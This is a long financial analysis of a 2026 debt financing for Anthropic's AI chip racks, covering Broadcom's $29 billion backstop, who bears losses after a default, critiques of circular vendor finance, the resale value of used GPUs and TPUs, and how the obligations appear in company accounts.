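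State regulators also disagree about how much capital insurers should hold against affiliated assets. Officials in New York and Virginia have expressed concern that Iowa, home to Athene's main regulator, requires too little, according to Insurance Business' *Apollo's Athene targets rivals in insurer asset debate*. The concern extends beyond Iowa because insurers sell annuities across the country. If an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its customers up to a limit and collect the money from other insurers. Competitors could therefore end up paying if Iowa's requirements are too lenient.

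How serious the problem is depends partly on which investments are counted. Lucas cites S&P figures in which privately placed bonds rose from 18.3% of insurers' bonds in 2021 to 23.4% in 2025. *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency*, a paper from the law and economics research centre ICLE, counts only direct loans and structured debt with private ratings, and puts these at about 6% of life insurers' main investment accounts. The A2 notes probably fit even this narrower definition. The rating agency KBRA argues in *Private Credit and Life Insurer Solvency* that critics' claims about insurers with private-equity owners go well beyond the evidence. KBRA sells private ratings and so has an interest in the outcome, but critics have not shown that the June notes received too high a rating.

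### Selling the notes on

When Apollo and Blackstone invited other investors into the deal in late May, they intended to keep "significant portions" of the debt themselves, according to Bloomberg reporting that MEXC reposted.

Benzinga's *Apollo And Blackstone Just Turned Broadcom, Anthropic's AI Chip Bet* (2026), published on 9 July, relays a Bloomberg report that investors would soon be able to trade the first part of the debt. The trades would fall under Rule 144A, an American rule that lets large institutions trade securities that the issuer has not registered for sale to the public. Only debt that the vehicle has already taken on can be traded, so the amount grows with each delivery of racks. Bloomberg's sources expected about $15 billion to be available by early 2027, or a little over two-fifths of the total.

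Trading would give the notes a market price. The price of the A2 notes would partly reflect investors' confidence in Broadcom, while the price of the B notes would more clearly reflect their view of Anthropic and the resale value of its racks. Trading would also make it easier for Apollo to reduce its holding. Apollo's argument that it shares the risk with other investors is strongest while it keeps a large part of the debt, and none of the reports mentions a minimum it must hold.

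## Broadcom's promise to cover losses

Broadcom summarises its promise to cover losses on the A1 and A2 notes in a short paragraph that appears twice in its quarterly report for the period to 3 May 2026. It calls the other party "an investor partner" in Note 11 to the accounts and names Apollo near the end of the report.

### What Broadcom has disclosed

Broadcom describes the promise as a backstop for "the customer's lease obligations". Each batch of racks that enters service adds to the rent Anthropic owes, so the amount covered grows towards the $29 billion maximum. It shrinks as Anthropic pays. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom says it has "various remedies", including taking over the lease and selling the racks.

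Quartz, citing Bloomberg, instead calls the promise a "residual value support agreement" and reports that Broadcom must pay whatever the A1 and A2 holders are still owed after a sale of the chips. That mostly fits Broadcom's description, but the name is confusing. Residual value support normally protects investors if equipment is worth less than expected at the end of a lease, even if the tenant has made every payment. Broadcom, however, ties its promise to the customer's lease obligations and mentions its remedies only in connection with a default.

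The difference would matter if Anthropic paid all its rent and the vehicle still had debt left. In the earlier illustration where resale must repay the last $6.9 billion, up to $2.4 billion of that could be senior debt. Under ordinary residual value support, Broadcom would pay whatever part of the $2.4 billion the sale of the racks didn't cover. Under the promise it describes, Broadcom would probably owe nothing, because Anthropic would have no lease obligations left. The parties may have avoided this by setting the rent high enough to repay all the senior debt, so that only the B holders and Atlas depend on the resale price after five years. This is an inference, though it would be consistent with the senior notes' investment-grade ratings.

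Broadcom's promise must also cover principal, because interest on the senior notes is only about $1.7 billion a year and the promise has a maximum of $29 billion. It may cover interest as well. If selling the racks took six months, another $0.6 billion of interest would build up on $20 billion of senior debt, and Broadcom does not disclose who would pay it.

### Who loses what after a default

If the racks are sold after a default, the vehicle uses the proceeds to repay the senior holders, and Broadcom then covers what they are still owed, according to Epoch AI. Let S be the senior debt outstanding, J the junior debt, R the sale proceeds and C the most that Broadcom can owe. Then:

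Broadcom pays = min(C, max(0, S − R))

B holders recover = min(J, max(0, R − S))

Senior holders lose = max(0, S − R − C)

Here "max" means the larger of two amounts and "min" the smaller. If the sale proceeds are less than the senior debt, Broadcom pays the difference, up to its limit.

Suppose Anthropic defaults after the vehicle has repaid a third of each class. The senior holders are then owed $20 billion and the B holders $3 billion. The results for four possible sale prices, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

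| Sale proceeds (R) | Broadcom pays | Senior holders receive | B holders receive | Atlas receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 2 |

If the racks sell for $8 billion, Broadcom pays $12 billion and the B holders lose everything. If they sell for $21 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the B holders recover $1 billion of their $3 billion. The resale price of used AI chips is hard to predict, but it matters mainly to Broadcom, the B holders and Atlas, because the senior holders get their money back in every case.

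Broadcom owes nothing if a sale brings at least $20 billion, and it gains nothing from a higher price. The B holders, however, would lose their entire investment at $20 billion and recover all of it at $23 billion. If Broadcom controls the sale, it has a reason to accept a quick offer of $20 billion, while the B holders would rather wait for $23 billion. The contract may require Broadcom to seek the best price, but Broadcom doesn't mention such a duty in its summary.

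If Broadcom took over the lease, it would owe the rent and could use the racks itself or rent them to another AI developer. Suppose three years remain, the rent is $8.2 billion a year and a new tenant will pay only $5 billion. Broadcom would lose $3.2 billion a year, or $9.6 billion in total. That is less than the $12 billion it would pay after a sale for $8 billion, and it could spread the cost over three years. The B holders could also do better than after a sale, because if Broadcom paid the full rent, the vehicle could keep paying them, even though Broadcom never promised to protect them. But the contract might prevent those payments by making Broadcom responsible only for the part of the rent that repays senior debt.

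Broadcom also has reason to prefer taking over the lease because more than a gigawatt of used TPUs, if put up for sale at once, would compete with the new chips it wants to sell. But taking over the lease saves money only if someone will pay to use the racks. If Anthropic failed because demand for AI had collapsed, Broadcom might struggle to find a tenant at a reasonable rent.

### Why the maximum is below $30 billion

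Broadcom backs $30 billion of notes but reports a maximum exposure of $29 billion. Before the company disclosed that figure, press estimates put the backstop at $30 billion or $31 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The $31 billion figure matches an earlier version of the deal with $25 billion of A2 notes, described in Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 Reconstructed From the Record*.

Broadcom has not explained the missing $1 billion. The most likely reason is that the senior debt will never reach $30 billion, because Anthropic will start paying rent on the first racks before the last ones arrive. Suppose the vehicle draws the senior debt in 16 equal monthly stages and repays each in equal monthly instalments over five years, at an average interest rate of 5.6%. By the time it draws the last stage, it has repaid about $3.3 billion of the earlier ones, so the senior debt peaks at about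 $26.7 billion. Slower repayment would raise the peak, which would be $29 billion if the vehicle repaid only $1 billion before the last draw.

If that is the reason, the $29 billion may be an estimate of the highest balance rather than a negotiated limit. Cape Fear Advisors point out that American accounting rules require a guarantor to disclose the most it could have to pay, before subtracting anything it might recover. A company that guaranteed the whole senior balance would therefore report the highest level it expected that balance to reach. The $29 billion would then be consistent with Quartz's report that Broadcom must cover the full amount outstanding.

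The parties may instead have agreed to a true cap that leaves the senior lenders with a small risk of loss. With $30 billion outstanding and a cap of $29 billion, the senior lenders would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion, about 3% of what they cost. Even if the racks sold for nothing, the senior lenders would lose only about three cents on the dollar.

Broadcom's $29 billion backstop is smaller than Anthropic's total rent, which comes to about $41 billion over five years in the earlier illustration. About $36 billion of that rent would still be unpaid when the last racks arrived. Broadcom describes the backstop as covering lease obligations, but its size is much closer to the amount of senior debt the rent is meant to repay.

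### How it differs from other guarantees

If Broadcom had borrowed the money and bought the racks itself, it would have owed interest and principal whether or not Anthropic paid, and its lenders would have had a claim on the whole company. Under the backstop, Broadcom pays nothing as long as Anthropic pays its rent. Still, S&P Global Ratings called the backstop a "debt-like obligation" with a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit, according to a report by The Information cited in Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*. The most Broadcom could have to pay under the backstop is about half of the $59.4 billion it already owed at the start of August.

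An ordinary loan guarantee usually protects lenders better than Broadcom's backstop does. If a parent company guarantees a subsidiary's bank loan and the subsidiary misses a payment, the bank can normally demand the money from the parent without first selling the subsidiary's assets. Under the arrangement Epoch AI describes, the racks are sold before Broadcom pays. The senior holders may therefore have to wait for their money, though they should receive the same amount unless the shortfall exceeds Broadcom's maximum.

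Meta gave a more usual kind of residual value guarantee for Hyperion, its data-centre campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of the $27 billion project. Meta kept 20% and agreed to rent the campus, but the first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend. Meta could therefore leave long before investors had recovered their money, so it promised a capped cash payment if it left during the first 16 years of operation and the campus was worth too little.

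Meta's guarantee protects investors if Meta chooses to leave Hyperion, as it is free to do, while Broadcom's protects them if Anthropic breaks its contract. Meta could leave while highly profitable, in which case it could easily afford the payment, but Broadcom is likely to have to pay only if Anthropic is in serious trouble. Hyperion's building and large power connection can also serve several generations of chips, whereas Anthropic's racks may be out of date before the lease ends.

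Hyperion's investors depend on Meta for both the rent and the guarantee, so they would lose both if Meta failed. The June lenders have promises from two companies, Anthropic and Broadcom, which is safer unless both have financial trouble at the same time. That could happen, because a collapse in AI spending would reduce Anthropic's income, Broadcom's chip sales and the price of used racks.

Google's support for the buildings that will house Anthropic's equipment is closer to Broadcom's promise. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can pay rent that Fluidstack misses and take over the lease, or make a payment that reduces the project's debt. Epoch AI reports that Google received rights to buy shares in the site's developer in return. Broadcom mentions no fee or shares in its summary of the backstop, so its reward may just be the chip sales. Even with Google's support, the Lake Mariner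 debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 notes. Epoch AI suggests lenders were worried about construction delays and the conditions attached to Google's promise.

SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, guarantees a minimum revenue to smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips. In exchange, Nvidia receives a share of what they earn above that minimum. This arrangement exposes Nvidia to weak demand even if nobody defaults. Broadcom takes less risk from a mild downturn, since Anthropic still owes its rent, but it has no disclosed share of any extra profit from the racks.

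### The charge of circular finance

Critics call such arrangements circular because the supplier helps customers buy its products. *Broadcom*, a post by the investment blogger techstock01, compared the June deal to Nvidia's dealings with CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips, and complained, "You are financing your customers!" The post acknowledges that Apollo and Blackstone provide the loans, but objects to Broadcom's guarantee behind them.

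The best-known precedent is from the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent money to new telephone and internet companies, which spent it on the lenders' equipment. By late 2000 Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees. In 1998 it had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of them, a young telecoms company called Winstar. When investors stopped funding companies like Winstar, many soon failed. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million, and Lucent lost the loans and the future orders at the same time.

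Applied to Broadcom, the argument has four premises:

1. Broadcom profits from the sales that it supports.
2. Anthropic could not buy so much equipment without that support.
3. Broadcom receives the revenue years before anyone knows whether Anthropic will pay all its rent.
4. A fall in demand would hurt Anthropic, the value of the racks and Broadcom at the same time.

The conclusion is that Broadcom's sales make demand look stronger than it is, and that the losses will come when Broadcom is least able to cover them.

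Broadcom profits from the sales. In the quarter to May, its chip business made an operating profit of about 62% of revenue, before costs such as staff share awards that Broadcom does not allocate to its divisions. If $20 billion of the $35 billion reached Broadcom and earned that margin, the profit would be $12.4 billion, though the real margin on custom AI chips may well be lower. At 62%, a default that cost Broadcom $12 billion, as in the hypothetical sale for $8 billion, would wipe out almost all the profit. If the chance of such a default were one in ten, Broadcom's average loss would be $1.2 billion, which is small compared with the profit. Broadcom could therefore have a good commercial reason to offer the backstop even if it knows that Anthropic might fail.

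It is harder to show that Broadcom's support created the demand. Anthropic had real users, fast-growing revenue and a shortage of compute, whereas Winstar was still trying to find enough customers for the network it was building. Outside investors also put $4.5 billion into the June deal's B notes without Broadcom's protection, and they would lose their money before Broadcom lost any. Lucent's own loans to its customers did not test whether outside investors would take that kind of risk.

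But $4.5 billion is only 13% of the debt, and Broadcom supported the rest. Epoch AI also notes that much of the financing for Anthropic's expansion was arranged before its revenue jumped. Critics can reasonably argue that the backstop let Anthropic order more equipment, and order it sooner, than it could have if lenders had relied on its credit alone. That increased Broadcom's sales, but it doesn't mean the demand for Claude is fictitious.

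The timing of the revenue is less of a problem than it was for Lucent. When Lucent lent a customer the price of its equipment, it received no net cash from the sale until the customer repaid the loan. In the June deal, outside lenders provide the cash when the racks arrive. Broadcom's accounts show little sign that it is waiting much longer for customers to pay. Unpaid customer bills equaled about 42 days of sales in early August, up from about 36 days the previous November. Even so, a sale Broadcom has backed is less final than an ordinary one, because Broadcom could have to give back much of the money years later.

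The critics' strongest argument is that Broadcom's losses would come at the same time. Broadcom (2026) reported $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the quarter to 2 August, or 56% of its total revenue. If demand for AI fell far enough for Anthropic to default, Broadcom would probably be selling fewer chips to its other customers too. The racks would also be worth less, which would increase what Broadcom owed on the backstop. Telecoms suppliers faced a similar combination when used equipment from failed carriers came onto a market that already had too much of it.

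Broadcom could nevertheless afford to pay. It generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment) in the same quarter, and at that rate would generate $29 billion in a little over six months. It also held $24.0 billion in cash, whereas Lucent had little to spare when its customers began to fail.

A fairer test leaves out the AI business, because the backstop matters most when that business is doing badly. Broadcom's software division made an operating profit of $5.6 billion in the quarter to May, or about $22.6 billion a year at the same pace. That would cover the full $29 billion in about 15 months, before taxes, interest and the costs that Broadcom does not allocate to its divisions. Broadcom would also have its own debt to service, and it pays shareholders about $3.1 billion in dividends every quarter. It might have to cut the dividend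 or borrow more, but this promise alone would be unlikely to make it fail.

The $29 billion maximum gives Broadcom limited protection, because it is large enough to cover nearly all the senior debt. Broadcom is protected mainly by the B notes and Atlas's equity, which absorb losses first, and by the rent that Anthropic pays before any default. Halfway through the leases, the most Broadcom could lose would be far below $29 billion.

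The June deal alone therefore could not bring Broadcom down, but the comparison with Lucent becomes more serious as Broadcom makes further promises that depend on the same tenant and the same kind of equipment. In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion financing for Anthropic's next batch of chips, with Broadcom supporting an amount equal to all the debt with first claim on the equipment.

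## What used AI chips are worth

If Anthropic stops paying, the size of the loss depends largely on residual value, meaning what the racks would fetch if sold or leased again. Cape Fear Advisors found no figure for it in any filing connected with the deal. The closest evidence comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), the AI chips that Nvidia sells, because many companies rent them out and a few sell them second-hand.

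### A chip can work and still be worth little

People who disagree about how long AI chips last are often measuring different things. A chip's working life ends when it breaks. Its accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the purchase cost as an expense, called depreciation. A chip also has a second-hand price, and a value to whoever runs it in a site that already has power, cooling and networking. Rajgopal (2026) warns in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that specialised equipment can sell for far less than it is worth to its present user, because nobody else needs it.

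Few chips break. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from the American supercomputing centre NCSA, which replaced only six of 1,056 Nvidia chips. The centre had run 448 of them for about two and a half years and the rest for about five months, so it replaced fewer than 1% a year. In September 2026 Google Cloud stopped renting out its last P100s, Nvidia chips launched nine years earlier, although they still worked.

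Nvidia's A100 shows how a chip can lose its value while it still works. Amazon's cloud business charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020. By September 2026 the rent had fallen to between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour, while power and space cost about $0.40. At $1.30 an hour, an A100 that is busy 70% of the time earns its owner about $5,500 a year after those costs. If newer chips pushed the rent down to $0.45, the A100 would do the same work but earn about $300 a year, and a buyer who had to move and reinstall it might offer nothing. If electricity at the site were scarce, the owner might do better to scrap it and use its power for a newer chip.

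### Rents and resale prices

The H100, the A100's successor, has the best-documented prices. These figures, in dollars per chip per hour, come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

| Period | Market average | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 3.60 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |

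Contract prices rose by almost 40% in the five months to March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes this to AI agents, image and video generation, and a memory shortage that delayed new servers. Some customers renewed H100 contracts from two or three years earlier at the same rate. The market average barely moved, probably because providers seldom change their posted prices, even when they have sold out.

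The market average fell by about 24% a year from the second half of 2023 to November 2026, when it stood at $2.82. The middle of the contract range fell by only about 8% a year up to April 2026. The average fell faster mainly because short-term renters were paying more than twice the contract price at the start.

Older chips have done worse. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı 2026) compares median posted rents in October 2024 and November 2026. Rents for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while rents for older models fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures are rough because the mix of listings changes from month to month, but they suggest that rents can go several years without falling and then drop by 40% in two. The vehicle's racks will be about five years old when their leases end.

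A chip's resale value normally falls faster than its rent, because the buyer of an older chip gets fewer years of use. If a chip is useful for six years and its rent never changes, it has half its earnings left after three years.

Records of actual sales are scarce. Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026) describes the broadest public record, in which 10,911 used GPUs sold for a total of $26.3 million over three years. The June financing is more than 1,300 times that total. The GPUs sold for an average of about $2,400 each, so most were probably old or modest models. Wing VC also estimates prices for equipment two or three years old. A buyer taking over a running cluster might pay 50–70% of its price when new. In a distressed sale where the buyer must remove the machines, the price might be 30–50%, before the cost of installing them elsewhere.

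Lenders have mostly avoided relying on such figures. Wing VC searched a recent loan agreement of CoreWeave, which borrows against its GPUs, and found no mention of appraisals or residual value. In August Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of the value of data centres for OpenAI but excluded its own chips. Wing VC concludes that even Nvidia won't put a minimum price on them. That is a lot to infer from one contract, since Nvidia kept a separate right to repossess the chips. Broadcom, however, did take on the risk of low resale prices when it backed the June notes.

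### The dispute over accounting lives

The large cloud companies don't agree on how long to depreciate their servers. On 1 January 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which reduced its depreciation for the year by $2.9 billion, according to the research service Hudson Labs. On the same day Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five. Amazon attributed the change to "the increased pace of technology development", as quoted in *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025).

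Microsoft depreciates servers and network equipment over two to six years. It last changed its estimate in July 2022, raising it from four years to six, as Hudson Labs also report. Two more recent changes do not cover AI chips. Microsoft has extended the life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, according to CFO Dive, and Meta now depreciates some non-AI servers over seven years, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Among smaller companies, CoreWeave assumes a six-year life, while Nebius assumes four years for the same hardware.

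The investor Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, thinks these lives are too long. In posts that began in November 2025, he accused Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle of understating depreciation by about $176 billion in total from 2026 to 2028. He estimates that Oracle's reported earnings for 2028 will be 26.9% too high and Meta's 20.8%, according to *The Useful Life Question*. Wing VC reports that Burry and another prominent sceptic, Jim Chanos, put the true economic life of a chip at two to three years. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagreed in November 2026, arguing that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

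The H100 renewals are evidence against Burry's view, because customers would not pay the original rent for three-year-old chips that were no longer useful. But the customers renewed during a shortage, so the renewals are weaker evidence that chips will earn well for six years in an ordinary market.

Rajgopal points out that the accounting can be wrong even if old chips still work, because an owner may earn most of the money early but spread the cost evenly. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 would earn about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two. Spreading the purchase price evenly means an expense of $6,667 a year, which makes a company with mostly new chips look unusually profitable. But Zeoli assumes that the owner charged the average market rent. An owner with one-year contracts would have started at less than half that rent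 and received the money much more evenly.

The price of a used rack matters more to the vehicle's lenders than this dispute does, and assuming a longer useful life in the accounts doesn't raise that price.

### Who would want used TPUs

TPUs have no comparable record of resale prices, because Google kept most of them for itself and its cloud customers. The best evidence that they stay useful as they age is a remark in a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint* by Amin Vahdat, who oversees Google's AI infrastructure: "Our 7- and 8-year-old TPUs have 100 percent utilization." He added that customers prefer the latest chips but accept whatever they can get. This is encouraging for owners of five-year-old racks, though Google runs its old chips in its own sites with its own software, and probably has few of them by today's standards. Utilization also doesn't measure how much each hour of work is worth.

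The companies that would normally buy used AI hardware have shown little interest in TPUs. Executives of Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave, which all rent out GPUs, said in spring 2026 that they weren't planning to adopt TPUs soon, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius said that 99% of the demand it sees is for Nvidia chips, and that the few customers who ask for TPUs have often worked at Google. All three companies have close ties to Nvidia, so they are not neutral. But even Google's cloud rents out Nvidia chips because many customers work with Nvidia's software, according to heise online's *Nvidia competition*.

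A buyer of used TPUs would also depend on Google's software. Google's XLA compiler translates programs into instructions for the chip, and engineers have to write special routines to get the best speed. Google is trying to make this easier with TorchTPU, which lets developers use TPUs directly from PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that TorchTPU was still in private testing in September, with a public release planned for October. TorchTPU still relies on XLA and the special routines, so someone who bought the racks in 2031 would need Google to keep supporting that generation of chips. Nvidia ended software support for its Volta chips after about eight years, which would be long enough here if Google did the same.

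There is also a good case that demand will be strong. Ibarra and colleagues tested Ironwood, the TPU generation that the racks probably contain, against Nvidia's B200 and B300. At one common speed, Ironwood produced a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for about $0.18, compared with $0.22 for the B200 and $0.28 for the B300. Nvidia kept its lead in a lower-precision number format that Ironwood does not handle directly. Google has already launched its next inference chip, TPU 8i, which does handle that format, so the racks will have a better successor before the last of them arrive.

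More companies are starting to use TPUs too. Meta rents them from Google Cloud and has discussed buying some for its own data centres, according to *Meta signs multibillion-dollar deal to rent Google TPUs for AI training* (Gülen, 2026). Blackstone, one of the June lenders, is investing $5 billion in a new TPU cloud company with Google, and the company plans to have 500 megawatts running in 2027, according to Futuriom's *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service* (2026). But this growth will also bring more equipment onto the market. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Google will sell 7.7 GW of TPU systems between mid-2026 and the end of 2028, several times the capacity in the June deal.

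The lenders' best hope after a default is that someone takes over the racks where they stand. Google is an obvious candidate because it knows how to run them. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts in 2026 that it would use more outside capacity while it built its own, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Google could also keep the racks in place by taking over the building lease, as its agreement at Lake Mariner allows. Another AI laboratory might want the racks too, especially if it bought Anthropic's models, which already run on TPUs.

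Such a buyer would avoid the cost and delay of moving the equipment, but it might not pay much for this. Suppose the racks are worth 60% of their original price to Google in place and 30% to anyone who has to move them. If no other company wants to run them in place, Google only has to offer slightly more than 30%. The price would move towards 60% only if Meta, Blackstone's new company or another laboratory bid against Google. The market could therefore be thin, with few bidders, even if demand for computing is strong.

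### Selling in a slump

Anthropic is most likely to default when demand for AI has fallen, which is also when used chips would sell for less. Because of this correlated risk, resale prices from years of strong demand are a poor guide to what lenders would recover.

Suppose the racks would sell for 60% of their cost in a healthy market and 20% in a slump, and the chance of a slump is one in ten. The average price is then 56% of cost. Suppose also that Anthropic has a 1% chance of defaulting in a healthy market and a 30% chance in a slump. About three-quarters of defaults would then happen in slumps, so the average price after a default would be only 29% of cost, about half the overall average.

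Anthropic could also fail in a healthy market, for example by losing its customers to a rival. The rival would then need more computing capacity, which would support the price of used GPUs. It would support the price of used TPUs less, because Anthropic is one of the largest users of TPUs. Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029. If Anthropic failed and nobody took over its business, much of the demand for TPUs would disappear.

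### How much debt the racks would cover

The table below uses the earlier repayment schedule of five equal yearly instalments at 6% interest, and assumes that the vehicle buys $35.3 billion of racks at once. The last three columns show the debt, in billions of dollars, that would remain after selling the racks if they lost 20%, 35% or 50% of their remaining value each year.

| End of year | Debt left | 20% a year | 35% a year | 50% a year |
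|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 21.9 | 0 | 7.0 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 0 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 0 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the two steeper cases, the shortfall is largest after two years, when the racks have lost most of their value but the vehicle still owes nearly two-thirds of its debt. The B holders and Broadcom would bear that loss. The real figures would be less regular, because the racks arrive in stages and would differ in age when sold.

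Wing VC's estimates help show which column is most realistic. For equipment two and a half years old, they imply that a running cluster loses about 13–24% of its value a year, close to the 20% column. In a distressed sale the loss is 24–38% a year, so the 35% column is a better guide if the buyer has to remove the racks. A fall of 50% a year would be worse than either range, but it is still possible because the estimates are for GPUs and come from a period of strong demand.

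The June lenders have an unusually small cushion against such falls. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that lenders typically advance 70–80% of the value of GPUs, but the vehicle is borrowing about 98% of the money it raises. If it had borrowed 75%, the shortfall after two years in the 35% case would be $1.9 billion instead of $7.0 billion.

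The resale price could matter even if Anthropic pays all its rent. In the earlier illustration, $6.9 billion of debt remains after five years of rent. If the racks lost 20% of their value each year, they would then be worth $11.6 billion, enough to repay the debt. At 35% a year they would be worth $4.1 billion, leaving $2.8 billion unpaid, and at 50% the shortfall would be $5.8 billion.

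## Where the obligation appears in company accounts

Investors normally start with a company's balance sheet, which lists what it owns and owes on a given day, to find out who would bear such losses. Press accounts often describe the June financing as "off balance sheet". For example, the news site Forkast writes that Anthropic has put the hardware "entirely off its corporate balance sheet" and so escapes "the drag of hardware depreciation".

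An obligation is off-balance-sheet if a company must pay it, or might have to, but does not record it as a liability. The company may still describe it in the notes to its accounts, so it isn't necessarily hidden.

In the June financing, the vehicle's debt stays out of Anthropic's accounts unless accounting rules require Anthropic to report the vehicle as part of its own business. The rent goes onto Anthropic's balance sheet as each batch of racks enters service. Forkast is therefore probably right about the debt but wrong about the rent, except for racks Anthropic has not started using. The confusion may come from older rules, which let listed American companies leave most ordinary rentals off their balance sheets until 2019.

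### Who must consolidate the vehicle

A company consolidates another when it adds the other's assets, debts and income to its own accounts, as if the two were a single business. Normally the shareholder with most of the votes must consolidate. Votes matter little in a special-purpose company, because contracts settle most decisions in advance. The energy company Enron used such companies to keep debt out of its accounts before it collapsed in 2001, and American rule-makers then added a second test for who must consolidate.

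Under that test, a party must consolidate the vehicle if it both directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and bears its losses or receives its gains, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A party that meets only one of these conditions describes its interest in the notes to its accounts instead.

Apollo is the best candidate to consolidate the vehicle, because its business Atlas owns the vehicle, takes the first loss and keeps whatever remains at the end. The leases already fix the rent, so the main decisions left are what to do if Anthropic defaults and what to do with the racks after five years. Unless the contracts give those decisions to someone else, Apollo should consolidate. Its balance sheet would then include the vehicle's debt, minus any notes that Athene and other consolidated Apollo businesses hold, because a group cannot owe money to itself.

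Anthropic uses the racks but has no known share in the vehicle's gains or losses. It would have one if the lease let it buy the racks cheaply or made it guarantee their resale value. Its registration statement for the share sale suggests that it does not consolidate the vehicle. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic describes itself there as leasing chips directly. If Anthropic consolidated the vehicle, the lease between them would disappear from its accounts.

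Broadcom could lose far more than Atlas could, but it has little control over the vehicle while Anthropic keeps paying. After a default, Broadcom could take over the lease or sell the racks, and it might then meet both parts of the test. If it did, it would have to add the vehicle's remaining debt to its own when its AI business was probably weakening. Google has no disclosed interest in the vehicle.

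### How Anthropic records the rent

When a batch of racks enters service, Anthropic records a liability equal to the present value of the rent, meaning the future payments reduced to allow for interest. It also records its right to use the racks as an asset of about the same value.

Most of the vehicle's borrowing would appear on Anthropic's balance sheet as a lease liability. Discounted at 6%, the rent of $8.2 billion a year in the earlier illustration has a present value of $34.5 billion, the same as the vehicle's debt. If Anthropic used a 9% discount rate, the liability would be $31.9 billion. The actual liability would peak somewhat lower because the racks arrive in stages.

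Anthropic probably does not avoid depreciation either. American accounting rules treat a lease much like a purchase on credit if it covers most of the asset's useful life, or if the present value of the rent is close to the asset's full price. Companies commonly set these thresholds at 75% of the life and 90% of the price. A five-year lease on racks that last six years covers 83% of their life, and the present value of the rent, $34.5 billion, is 98% of the money raised to buy them. Anthropic would depreciate the asset by $6.9 billion a year and also record interest, for a total cost of about $9.0 billion in the first year and $7.4 billion in the fifth.

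Before a lease begins, the tenant records no liability and reports the amount only in a note. By 30 June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and Global Data Center Hub reports that they start between 2026 and 2028. Most of the rent under the vehicle's leases should be in that figure, because those leases existed by 8 June and few of the vehicle's racks could have arrived by the end of the month. The rent, about $41 billion over five years, would be roughly an eighth of the total.

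Nearly all the rent could therefore fairly be called "off balance sheet" in the summer of 2026. That description will no longer fit well by the summer of 2027, when Epoch AI expects the vehicle to have paid for about two-thirds of the racks.

### Broadcom's maximum and its unnamed customer

Broadcom must report its $29 billion maximum before subtracting any recoveries, which is a sensible rule when resale prices are uncertain. Suppose the senior lenders are owed $20 billion. If guarantors could subtract recoveries, one that expected the racks to sell for $18 billion could report a risk of $2 billion, while one that expected $8 billion would report $12 billion. Neither would have a record of used TPU prices to support its estimate. The maximum is based on the contract and the expected debt, so it depends much less on the guarantor's optimism, but it does not measure how likely a loss is.

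Of all the obligations in the deal, Broadcom's $29 billion backstop best fits the phrase "off balance sheet". Broadcom's balance sheet for 3 May shows $91.5 billion of liabilities, which exclude the backstop because Broadcom made that promise five weeks later. It disclosed the promise as an event after the end of the quarter. Later balance sheets should include only a small part of the $29 billion, because a guarantor normally records the initial value of its promise, roughly the fee an outsider would charge, plus any losses it expects. Epoch AI's upper bound on the backstop's value is the gap of 2.75 percentage points between the A2 and B rates. If the vehicle borrowed all $30 billion of senior debt at once and repaid it over five years in equal instalments, that gap would come to about $2.6 billion.

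Broadcom's expected sales are easier to find, though it doesn't name any customers there either. On 3 May it had about $164.6 billion of firmly contracted future revenue and expected to earn about 30% of it within a year. The total includes a long-term contract for custom AI chips that Broadcom signed that quarter.

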